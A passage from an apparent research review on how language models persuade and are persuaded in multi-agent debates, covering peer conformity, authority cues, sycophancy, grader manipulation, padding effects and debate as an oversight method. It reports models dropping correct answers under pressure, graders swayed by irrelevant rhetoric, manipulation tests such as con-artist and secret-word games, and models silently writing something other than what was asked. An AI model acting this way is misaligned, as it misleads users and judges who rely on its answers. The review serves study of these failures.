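Qu and colleagues caution that the questions a model missed at first are probably harder than those it got right, which limits how much any peer can help. They also note that peers gave only a letter, without reasons, so a model that could not solve a question had no new way to check the answer. A vote can be enough to make an unsure model abandon a right answer, but the model may need an explanation to recognise a right answer it had missed.

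Following a unanimous group can be reasonable, because agreement among six peers is strong evidence if they answered independently and each is usually right. In this experiment a script wrote the peers' answers, so their agreement was not evidence, but the receiver had no way to know that. The 62.9% therefore applies only once a wrong unanimous group has formed, and doesn't measure how often such groups form. They do form among copies of one model, since Batra's copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debating than after reconsidering alone.

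Wrong groups also affected models that were already wrong. When all six peers chose the same wrong option, 56.8% of the initially wrong answers moved to that option, compared with 20.7% that switched to a different wrong answer under mixed peers. These changes are not included in the correction or corruption rate, but they turn scattered errors into a shared one that a majority vote can no longer correct.

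### Authority labels

Qu and colleagues also gave some peers a title, such as "team leader" or "research director". One title had a small effect. With mixed peers, it raised corruption from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered correction from 32.7% to 30.4%. With unanimous peers, it raised both rates by about 2 points. A title therefore made models follow the group slightly more without helping them tell right from wrong.

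Qu and colleagues also raised the number of titled peers from one to five. Models then moved toward the titled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. The remaining untitled peers always backed the opposite answer, so the change also turned a minority of one against five into a majority of five against one. Hao's GPT-4o copies responded strongly to such a change in numbers when nobody had a title. Most of the increase may therefore come from the number of peers on each side rather than from their titles.

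Giving the persuader a title such as "supervisor" can also make a model harder to persuade. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions and followed each with up to four messages arguing for the false answer. Their robustness score is the share of questions on which these messages did not talk a model out of a right answer. On general-knowledge questions, presenting the persuader as a supervisor made Llama 3.3-70B easier to persuade, lowering its score from 45.3% to 31.6%, but made Mistral 7B harder to persuade, raising its score from 8.9% to 27.4%.

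A stated track record persuades models more consistently than a title. Shapira and colleagues gave four 2026 models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna) questions from MMLU-Pro with an added claim backing a wrong answer, and varied the claim's source. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt reported a higher past accuracy for the source. When a user and a more credible source backed two different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers usually sided with the source. Favoring the more credible source is reasonable when its stated record is true, but it leaves the models open to false records, which they have no way to check.

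### Why prompts do not make models discriminating

If models follow peers too readily, an obvious remedy is to make them think first. Qu and colleagues tried two versions. One told the model to reason step by step before each answer, and the other asked it to reflect on the whole conversation after its second answer and revise again if necessary. The rates below combine the prompts with and without a titled peer, so the starting figures differ slightly from those above:

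| Prompt | Corruption, six wrong peers | Correction, six right peers |
|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflection afterwards | 41.2% | 33.4% |

Both prompts cut corruption by more than 20 points and correction by about 20, so the models became more stubborn but hardly better at judging when to change their answers. With step-by-step reasoning, the share of wrong models that kept their original answer against six correct peers rose from 27.4% to 50.3%. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning stays in the conversation and anchors its next answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Reflection mostly sent models back to their first answer. It was slightly selective, undoing 47.9% of harmful changes and 29.8% of helpful ones.

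Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the model's peers. Extra stubbornness may help a model that usually works with weaker peers, but it makes a model with a stronger peer miss the corrections it most needs. Hussain and Nielbo found the same tradeoff with reflection across 23 other models.

Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for why the two rates are so hard to separate. When they instructed models not to give in to the user, without mentioning any other source, the models also followed reliable sources less. Among the frontier models, the two drops had a correlation of 0.87. Shapira and colleagues then searched two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for the parameters that most supported giving in to users. Setting 1,000 of these to zero, out of billions, made the models give in less and left their general abilities nearly intact, but it also made them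 accept fewer true corrections from credible sources. When they repeated the search using only examples of following a reliable source, about a third of the selected parameters were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with new examples. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same parameters but not all, so training methods may be able to strengthen one without the other.

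Asking a model to state its confidence can make it easier to persuade. Huang and colleagues had their models give a confidence score with each answer, since people who reflect on an opinion tend to hold it more firmly, but robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Confidence usually declined step by step before a model changed its answer, so the score may still be useful as a warning to whoever monitors a debate.

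### Escaping a wrong majority

A model needs something besides the vote to tell a right peer from a wrong one, and the most obvious candidate is the ability to work out the answer again. Wu and colleagues found some evidence for this in a November 2025 study using logic puzzles. Before each round of discussion, they recorded whether each model was in the majority or the minority and whether it was right. Every model that began in a correct majority still had the right answer afterwards more than 97% of the time. When models began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, compared with 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

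Such escapes from a wrong majority were rare, but they had the strongest positive link with a team's final accuracy of all the changes Wu and colleagues tracked, and the link was stronger on harder puzzles. The puzzles suit recovery because a solver can test any proposed answer against the clues. Even so, the stronger models stayed with the wrong majority about two times in three. Flash-Lite's rate varied noticeably between teams, so 3.6% is not a fixed property of that model.

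Solving a puzzle and learning from another model that can solve it are different skills. Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rate each argument for soundness, then measured how often teammates ended up right after reading a highly rated one. On puzzles with eight characters, teammates ended up right 80% of the time when GPT-5 mini had written the argument and 93% of the time when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini had. They conclude that weaker models cannot judge the quality of a strong teammate's reasoning.

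The comparison does not isolate that effect, because the two writers had different receivers. In the teams used for this analysis, GPT-5 mini argued with Qwen-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while GPT-4.1 mini argued with Qwen-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest solvers in the study. The 13-point gap could arise just because Gemini 2.5 Flash got more puzzles right whatever it read. The result fits the idea that a weak receiver makes poor use of good advice, but it doesn't show that the same receiver learns less from a stronger writer. Testing that would require giving both writers' arguments to the same receivers.

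### Larger models and rhetoric

Being good at solving a problem may not protect a model from rhetoric about it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to grade mathematical solutions from 0 to 5, each containing a deliberate error. They then added a sentence that had nothing to do with the mathematics, such as a claim that an expert had validated the solution, that 93% of people agreed with it, or that it matched reasoning the grader had supported before. Appeals to the grader's own past judgments raised scores the most. On one benchmark, these appeals raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score from 3.88 to 4.19, or 8%.

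Larger graders were not reliably harder to persuade. Llama 3.1 70B inflated its scores in more of the 42 combinations of benchmark and persuasion technique than Llama 3.1 8B did, and GPT-4o did so in more than GPT-4o mini. Telling a grader to ignore persuasion helped against only some techniques. Asking Qwen2.5-14B to reason step by step tended to increase the inflation, because the model worked the persuasive sentence into its justification.

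These effects are weaker than the paper suggests when it concludes that every grader is vulnerable. The paper counted an attempt as successful if the average score rose at all. GPT-4o's scores for the solutions rose in 14 of the 42 combinations and fell in 28, and the claim of majority support lowered them on all six benchmarks. Qwen2.5-14B gave higher scores in 40 combinations and the 72B version in 30, although the larger model reacted more strongly to appeals to its past judgments. Because every solution was wrong, the test cannot distinguish a grader that recognizes empty rhetoric from one that resists all persuasion. The results do support the narrower claim that a larger model isn't automatically harder to sway.

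In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options on MMLU questions and showed these to models that had answered correctly. They switched off the models' extended reasoning and avoided wording that expressed social pressure. The share of right answers that a model gave up ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Within the Qwen3.5 series, this share fell as models got larger, from 64.3% at 4 billion parameters to 39.3% at 9 billion and 17.5% at 35 billion. Larger models did not always resist better across families. Llama-3.3-70B gave up 75.8% of its right answers, nearly twice the share of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

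Huang and colleagues found the reverse within an older Qwen series. Against repeated false messages, Qwen2.5-7B had an average robustness of 49.3%, compared with 32.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. The smallest model they tested, Llama 3.2-3B, scored 3.5%, and 82.5% of its answer changes came after just one message. The two studies used different generations of Qwen, different questions and a different number of messages, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they show that model size doesn't reliably predict resistance.

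Both studies measured only corruption. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, also measured correction, in eight models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A simulated user objected to each answer to a trivia question without giving the right one, for example by saying "That doesn't sound right to me." The ratio of corruption to correction fell from 5.0 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.7 in the 14-billion-parameter one, and from 3.6 to 1.0 across three Llama models. Aamir and Bin Adil had predicted that objections would turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right at every model size, but their results contradicted this.

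These figures qualify the claim that models are easier to mislead than to correct, since that imbalance seems to be partly a feature of very small models. In their earlier paper, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave up 41.8% of its right answers under objection and corrected only 12.5% of its wrong ones. Part of the imbalance comes from the task, because a model can lose a right answer to an open question by naming anything else, but to correct a wrong one it must find the right answer unaided.

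A ratio of 1.0 is still far from good discrimination, because objections turn wrong answers right and right answers wrong at the same rate. Any model that is usually right to begin with therefore loses accuracy.

### Frontier models under pressure

The results for the newest models show how readily each one changes its answer more clearly than how well it tells right suggestions from wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues compared how often a model adopted an answer suggested by a user with how often it adopted the same answer from a source the prompt described as reliable. On half the questions, the model had started out wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 followed the reliable source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, so its resistance to users is largely a general reluctance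 to change its answer. A test that measured only how often models give in to users would rank Opus 5 far ahead despite this reluctance. The averages combine right and wrong suggestions, so they cannot show which model was better at telling them apart. The suggestions also came without arguments.

The ranking of models by how easily they change their answers depends on how the objection is worded. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven frontier models on 240 short moral scenarios, comparing each reply with a control that omitted only the user's objection. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user merely questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13.1 points for the opinion and 21.7 for the question. Across models,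 the two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. In a debate between models, "the answer is B" may therefore persuade different models than "check your second step" does.

Persuadability also varies with how sure the model is of its answer. Huang and Zhang asked each model the same questions repeatedly to find the scenarios where its answers were divided. A stated opinion shifted Sonnet 5's answers by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten scenarios where they were most divided. Opus 5's answers did not shift even there. On arithmetic questions, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Measuring only how often answers change would class both models as persuadable, though only the first had reworked the problem.

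Models can also switch back and forth between answers during a long exchange. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tests models that reason at length before answering and then face eight rounds of challenge. The study classified 441 failures for Claude 4.5, 115 for Gemini 2.5, 92 for GPT-5.2 and 38 for GPT-5.1. In 94 of the Claude failures, the reasoning got worse in later rounds, and about the same number of Claude's conversations swung back and forth between answers. Comparing only the first and last answers misses this switching when a model ends on the answer it started with.

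A model that isn't swayed is equally hard to interpret when it judges other models' arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had 20 judge set-ups decide 15 appeal cases that had split the real judges. Four models of differing skill wrote the arguments and were randomly assigned to the two sides. Every judge favoured some advocates over others, whereas each advocate would have won half the time if the quality of the advocacy made no difference. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the more successful advocate won between 63% and 90% of cases, depending on the judge.

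The 63% is for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, a small model and, by this measure, the judge that the strongest advocates swayed least. Suttle and Lillis warn that a judge may be hard to sway either because it relies on its own analysis and departs from it only for good reason, or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and chooses by something irrelevant, such as which side came first. Their follow-up tests, which changed the order of the parties and presented arguments from one side only, suggest that the second explanation is true of at least some of the judges that seemed hardest to persuade.

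## Persuasive power: capability, reasoning, length and confidence

The preferences of Suttle and Lillis's judges show that the outcome of an argument depends on both the persuader and the receiver. Persuasive power is how often a persuader gets a receiver to accept the answer it argues for, whether or not that answer is right. In most tests, more capable models are somewhat more persuasive. But in several experiments the choice of receiver matters more than the choice of persuader, and length alone can make a message more persuasive.

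### Strong persuaders and weak receivers

In a study first posted in September 2025 and since revised, Zhao and colleagues ran their one-way test on MMLU questions with seven models, which tried to persuade one another in pairs. The models ranged from Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Three could run with or without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, so there were ten versions in all.

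Zhao and colleagues ranked the versions by their accuracy in mathematics. Each persuader generally succeeded more often against weaker receivers. With the same receiver, success rates hardly changed from the strongest persuader to the weakest. The test may understate a strong persuader's advantage, because the questions were easy enough for the receivers to answer alone. Every persuader also defended a wrong answer, so a strong model could not use its usual advantage of knowing the right answer and being able to explain it.

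Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, reached a similar result with a very different test. Nine small open-weight models played 18 invented people, such as a 52-year-old fisherman from Ghana, and discussed propaganda about the war in Ukraine. The persuader wrote a paragraph for or against a statement. The receiver answered five questions about the statement before and after reading the paragraph, and Roy recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible replies. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of answers:

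JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

P stands for the answers before reading and Q for the answers after. KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P × log(P ÷ M) over the five answers. The score is 0 when P and Q are the same and rises as they become more different.

Receivers' average scores across all persuaders ranged from about 0.04 for a small DeepSeek-R1 model to about 0.25 for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a sixfold difference. Persuaders differed much less. The best, Mistral-Nemo, averaged about 0.15, 26% above the weakest.

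Roy then paired four models from Alibaba's older Qwen1.5 series, ranging from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, with one another to separate the effect of size from that of design. Enlarging the persuader brought small gains and sometimes small losses. The receiver's size mattered much more, but persuasion did not rise or fall steadily with it. The 7-billion-parameter model was persuaded most and the 14-billion one hardly at all, with scores of 0.01 or less against the two smallest persuaders. Roy suggests that the 7-billion model understood the arguments well enough to be persuaded but lacked the stable views to resist. With only one model of each size, the 7-billion model's result could also be a quirk of that model.

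*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that, on moral dilemmas, models differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B changed their original choice in almost half of the scenarios, but persuasion had little effect when a scenario had a clear answer.

Other tests find larger differences between persuaders. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, used 961 claims on matters of opinion and 817 false answers to factual questions. The receiver rated its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 before and after the persuader argued for it. The score is the change in agreement as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

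score = (final − initial) ÷ (5 − initial) if agreement rose or stayed level

score = (final − initial) ÷ (initial − 1) if agreement fell

A receiver that moves from 2 to 4 scores 0.67, and one that moves from 4 to 2 scores −0.67. Larger models were generally more persuasive. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o outperformed Claude 3 Haiku by 30%, though the small GPT-4o mini did about as well as the larger models when each persuader sent only one message. The persuaders ranked in roughly the same order for opinions and falsehoods, and for short and long exchanges, but the ranking of the receivers changed. GPT-4o resisted a single message about an opinion better than most models, but over several messages it was persuaded more than GPT-4o mini was.

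In a conversation, the receiver may also persuade the persuader, which can distort the scores. On false claims, receivers' agreement rose during the exchange and then dropped when the program restated the claim and asked for a final opinion. Bozdag and colleagues think that stronger receivers had moved weaker persuaders toward the truth, so the receivers were agreeing with the persuaders' new position and their ratings were wrongly counted as support for the false claim. The scores are also noisy. Llama-3.1-8B's starting opinion matched the one it gave most often over five tries in only 16% of cases, compared with 57% to 75% for the other receivers.

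The clearest case of a strong persuader overwhelming a weak opponent comes from Ayromlou, Sehgal and Narayana (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval*. One Gemini model defended an opinion from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and another had up to 20 rounds to make it concede. After every round the defender told the persuader how convinced it was, on a scale of 1 to 10. Gemini 3 Flash was the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the weaker. The table shows how often the persuader won without any extra help:

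| Persuader | Against Flash | Against Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | 69.5% | 100% |
| Flash-Lite | 70.5% | 72.0% |

Flash needed 7.8 rounds on average to persuade Flash-Lite, while Flash-Lite needed 15.2 to persuade Flash. The paper lists the 69.5% and 72.0% each under a single model's name, which suggests but does not state that the same model played both parts. If so, the persuader's strength made no difference against the stronger defender but a very large difference against the weaker one. Neither model's ability alone predicts the outcome in these debates, because only a strong persuader facing a weak defender reached 100%.

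The percentages depend heavily on the defender's instructions. Ayromlou and colleagues told defenders not to concede until they had no counter-arguments left. Without those rules, the 69.5% rose to 85.5%. An unusually stubborn or unusually agreeable defender can therefore make two persuaders look equally good.

### What visible reasoning adds

In Zhao's experiments on MMLU, sending the persuader's extended reasoning along with its argument raised success by 21 points on average. The gain came from the receiver reading the reasoning, since hidden reasoning did not reliably improve the argument. With hidden reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash persuaded 8.7 points less often, Qwen3-32B 2.4 points less often, and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B 1.7 points more often. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model reasoning about a false answer comes up with objections to it, some of which end up in its argument.

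To find out which part of the extra text did the work, Zhao and colleagues replaced it. Hunyuan-7B wrote the arguments and Qwen2.5-7B received them, and the substitutes matched the length of the original reasoning except in the last row:

| Text sent with the argument | Receiver adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
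| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding produced 16.0 of the 19.5 points that real reasoning added, and repeating the conclusion produced more than real reasoning did. The receiver was evidently not checking steps. A further test varied the length of the substitutes:

| Text sent with the argument | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
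|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless padding | 47.0% | 52.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 62.3% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

Twenty tokens of the conclusion raised success by 16 points, while 20 tokens of padding had almost no effect. Padding had to reach about 500 tokens to match real reasoning, which averaged 362. So restating the answer and adding length are separate effects, and restating takes far fewer tokens. Further copies of the conclusion added little. When Zhao and colleagues fixed the length at 362 tokens and filled the rest with padding, one copy brought success to about 73%, and ten copies left it between 72.6% and 74.1%. Placing the conclusion at the start, in the middle or at the end made hardly any difference.

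These results show that a receiver can adopt a wrong answer without any valid reason for it. They don't show that logic is useless, because every message defended a wrong answer, for which no sound argument existed. A fair test of logic would also have the persuader defend the right answer and compare a valid proof with padding of the same length. Gemini's reasoning made the argument less persuasive than no reasoning, which suggests that content did matter. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning, but Gemini's working may also have mentioned the right answer or doubts about the wrong one, in which case the receiver was responding sensibly.

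The receiver, Qwen2.5-7B, also had little chance to check anything, because it is a small model without extended reasoning and was told to reply with a single letter. Zhao and colleagues ran the substitution test only on this pair, so it does not establish that padding would sway a current model that reasons before it answers.

An argument can become less or more persuasive when another model passes it on. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B to adopt a wrong factual answer 54.2% of the time when it argued directly, but only 19.6% of the time when Llama-3-8B read the argument and then made its own case to Hunyuan. This can fail because Llama rejects the wrong answer, or because it accepts the answer but argues for it badly. On matters of opinion, passing the argument through other models sometimes made it more persuasive. Llama-3-8B moved DeepSeek-R1 10.9% of the time directly, 31.7% of the time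 through two other models and 21.2% through three. Swapping the order of the two intermediate models lowered the 31.7% to 22.2%. When models in a team speak in turn, one model's persuasiveness may therefore depend on which models repeat its argument.

### Confidence

A persuader may win simply because it states its answer firmly. Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B's attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier token, or piece of text, affects what the model writes next. In the last layer, each token of the persuader's conclusion received an average of 0.63% of the attention, compared with 0.03% for each token of the explanation. Confident phrases such as "makes perfect sense" also received a large share. When they blocked the main tokens of the conclusion but left the reasoning in place, a receiver that had previously changed its answer kept its original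 one.

This is weak evidence about confidence because the conclusion names the option the persuader wants, so blocking it removes the answer as well as the confident tone. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and note that high attention to a phrase does not prove that the phrase caused the change. A direct test would present the same argument in hesitant and confident wording, but they did not run one. Its results would probably differ between receivers, since Huang and Zhang's models differed in whether a flat opinion or a doubtful question moved them more.

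### Do persuasive models also resist persuasion?

Zhao and colleagues and Roy give opposite answers to this question. Zhao and colleagues report that reasoning makes a model both more persuasive and harder to persuade. Roy observed that the best persuaders were also the easiest to persuade. Roy's observation comes from all nine models, not from the four Qwen sizes, and the full ranking supports it only weakly:

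| Model | Rank as persuader (1 = most persuasive) | Rank as receiver (1 = most resistant) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 1 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 9 |
| Phi-4 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 9 | 7 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.22, a slight tendency for better persuaders to resist less. With nine models, that is too small to distinguish from zero. The tendency comes mainly from Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini, which persuaded well and were easily persuaded. Llama-3.1-8B persuaded and resisted well, and Qwen1.5-7B did neither.

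The two studies also make different comparisons. Zhao and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning, while Roy compared different models. In Zhao's study, a persuader became more persuasive when it sent its reasoning to the receiver, but padding worked nearly as well. A receiver became harder to persuade when it reasoned before answering, which cut the persuader's success by 3.4 points when the persuader sent only its argument and by 10.4 points when it also sent its reasoning. Sending a long text and reasoning before answering are separate acts, so there is no reason to expect the models that are best at one to be best at the other.

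Differences in how the studies measure resistance may widen their disagreement. In Zhao's factual test, a receiver resists by keeping an answer known to be right, so knowledge helps it. Roy's test has no right answer to keep, and its score counts any change in the receiver's probabilities, even a move away from what the persuader argued. A receiver whose answers shift after almost any text would look easy to persuade on Roy's score. Phi-3-mini may be such a model, since it changed substantially whichever persuader it faced.

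Reasoning protected correct answers to factual questions more dependably than it protected opinions. Zhao and colleagues also tested opinions, using a score like Bozdag's, and they stress that Hunyuan-7B moved less with reasoning on (0.53) than off (0.87) when Qwen2.5-7B argued with it. But the other pairings did not show this protection. Hunyuan scored 0.79 either way against DeepSeek-R1, and reasoning changed its score by at most 0.04 against copies of itself.

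Roy's most resistant receiver was the small DeepSeek-R1 model, which learned from the output of a reasoning model. It had no opportunity to reason before it replied, because Roy read its answers from the probabilities of its first words. Its resistance must therefore have come from something else, although it seems to fit Zhao's result.

### Power without a stronger model

A model can become more persuasive without improving in general. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that larger models are generally more persuasive but that targeted training considerably narrows the gap. The training data included 1.57 million pairs of social media texts, which taught models to rewrite an unpersuasive message as a persuasive one with the same meaning. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), Cheng and You also significantly increased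 small models' persuasive gains through reinforcement learning. A small model trained to persuade could therefore become the most influential member of a team without being the most accurate.

Better strategy can have a similar effect without training. Ayromlou and colleagues collected argument patterns from forum debates in which someone had changed their mind, and removed the topic from each pattern. In every round, their system looked for the flaw in the defender's latest message and gave the persuader a pattern that had worked against a similar flaw. With this help, Flash-Lite's success rate against Flash rose from 70.5% to 78.5%.

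In one debate from this study, a long argument failed and a relevant one succeeded. The defender argued that swear words are harmless, but admitted that it stopped its own children from swearing to avoid trouble at school. An unaided Flash-Lite persuader ignored the admission, argued about stress hormones, and failed after 18 rounds and about 452,000 tokens. With the argument patterns, the persuader used the admission against the defender in the third round and won after nine rounds and about 92,000 tokens. A single debate that researchers chose as an illustration proves little, but the result is the opposite of what Zhao's padding results would predict. The defender's instructions probably explain the difference, because they required it to look for flaws in each argument before conceding, while Zhao's receiver replied with one letter.

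### Nine tests that rank models differently

So far, each study has used its own test of persuasion, and how persuasive a model appears could depend on the test. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. The models ranged from the small Llama-3.2-3B to five frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of the original tests a model had to persuade a copy of itself, so a good score could mean that it argued well or that it gave in easily. The researchers avoided this by using GPT-4.1 mini as the model to be persuaded wherever a test needed one.

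Seven models came first in at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two and last in another. Across the eight tests that gave consistent results when repeated on different items, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.25. Correcting for random error raised the average only to 0.29, so random error accounts for little of the disagreement. Most of the agreement between tests came from the smallest models, which were poor persuaders. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran on their own hardware, but 0.00 among the five frontier models. A frontier model's high score on one of these tests is therefore almost no help in predicting its rank on another.

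Dementaviciute and colleagues left out the test most like a consensus debate. In that test, the model argues for a wrong option in a group of three. The results were unreliable partly because a 512-token limit cut some messages short. When they removed the limit, the results became much more reliable and the ranking changed, with a correlation of only 0.21 between the old and new rankings. A limit on message length can therefore change which model appears most persuasive in this kind of debate.

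To see how far persuasive power follows general ability, Dementaviciute and colleagues gave each model a capability score, the average of its results on MMLU-Pro and on a test of following instructions. They then correlated this score with the model's rank in each persuasion test:

| What the persuader had to do | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Raise a receiver's support for a claim on a social issue | 0.90 |
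| Justify choosing one of two arguments | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Make a receiver say a secret word without noticing | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant receiver into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| Act as a con artist and obtain a donation | −0.04 |
| Convince a receiver of a false claim | −0.57 |

The test at the top is an adapted version of Bozdag's, and its ranking is closer to the capability score than to any other persuasion test. Capability also accounts for much of the agreement between tests. When Dementaviciute and colleagues removed its influence, the average correlation between two tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15. Larger models are also more persuasive to human readers, but in a large experiment that Dementaviciute and colleagues cite, most of that advantage disappeared once researchers accounted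 for basics such as staying on topic.

The five tests that call for open argument had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, compared with 0.03 for the three that call for manipulation. This grouping is tentative because it was no longer statistically significant after Dementaviciute and colleagues corrected for trying eighteen ways to sort the eight tests.

### Ability and willingness

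A model can score badly on a persuasion test because it argues poorly or because it declines to argue. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals as zero because a refused attempt persuades nobody. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of the secret-word game and, like OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, nearly always refused to play the con artist. Excluding refused or empty attempts from all the rankings raised the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34.

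These figures count only open refusals, and models also decline without saying so. In the false-claim test, each model had to write 1,320 paragraphs of misleading evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. Counting both open and unstated refusals, models declined to write between 12% (LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B) and 84% (Claude Fable 5.1) of the paragraphs as asked. Models that declined more often tended to rank lower, with a correlation of −0.81.

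In the paragraphs where models did argue as asked, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the receiver 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. Counting only these paragraphs also raised the test's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38. The capable models at the bottom of the ranking were there mainly because they would not argue for falsehoods. The 91% may slightly overstate how persuasive GPT-5.6 Sol is, since the claims it agreed to support could have been the easier ones to defend. Still, a low score on this test does not mean that a model is unable to mislead.

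Researchers can also measure willingness to persuade by itself. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes a test that has a model talk with a simulated person and records whether the model tries to persuade at all. The result does not depend on how easily the simulated person changes their mind, but it also cannot show who would win an argument.

The persuader's willingness to defend wrong answers may help to explain why its strength mattered so little in Zhao's factual experiments. If the more capable models argued half-heartedly for wrong answers, or let the right answer slip into their arguments, their extra ability would not show. Zhao and colleagues did not measure this, though they left o4-mini out of their opinion experiments because it refused many of the questions.

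Reluctance should matter much less in consensus debate, where each model argues for its own answer. Bozdag and colleagues found that most models persuade better when they agree with the claim they are defending. Of Dementaviciute's tests, the five that ask for open argument are closest to this setting. More capable models tended to persuade better in them, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.90, but all five concern opinions, requests or style. A capable model that believes a wrong answer to a factual question is both able and willing to defend it.

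## Truth advantage: whether the correct side wins more often as debaters grow stronger

When both sides can argue well, a debate only helps a judge if the model with the right answer argues better. Truth advantage measures whether it does. It is how much more often a debater wins when it argues for the correct side than when it argues for the wrong side:

truth advantage = (win rate on the correct side) − (win rate on the wrong side)

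A more skilled debater usually wins more often on both sides, but the difference between the two win rates can grow, stay the same or shrink. In this made-up example, a debater faces the same opponents before and after an upgrade:

| | Wins on the correct side | Wins on the wrong side | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| After, if skill helps the truth more | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
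| After, if skill helps both sides equally | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| After, if skill helps falsehood more | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

When two copies of one model debate, every win for one side is a loss for the other. The two win rates then add up to 100%, and the correct side's win rate is simply the judge's accuracy:

truth advantage between copies = 2 × (judge's accuracy) − 100%

If a judge is right 76% of the time, the correct side has an advantage of 52 percentage points (76% minus 24%). Some of that advantage may not come from the arguments, because a judge that already knows the answer will pick the correct side whatever the debaters write. A study therefore also has to measure the judge's accuracy without the debate.

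### Why the truth should win, and why it might not

Irving, Christiano and Amodei make the case for a truth advantage in *AI safety via debate*, claiming that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, models that train to win debates should learn to be honest, since an honest answer is the hardest to beat. Whether the claim holds depends on what the liar, the opponent and the judge can each do.

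Debate favors the truth only if a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Irving and colleagues imagine two players describing a photograph to a judge who cannot see it. Each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that a certain spot is a cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass, but then the area just above or below it should also be green. Each new lie has to fit more facts, until the players disagree about a single pixel and the honest one reveals it.

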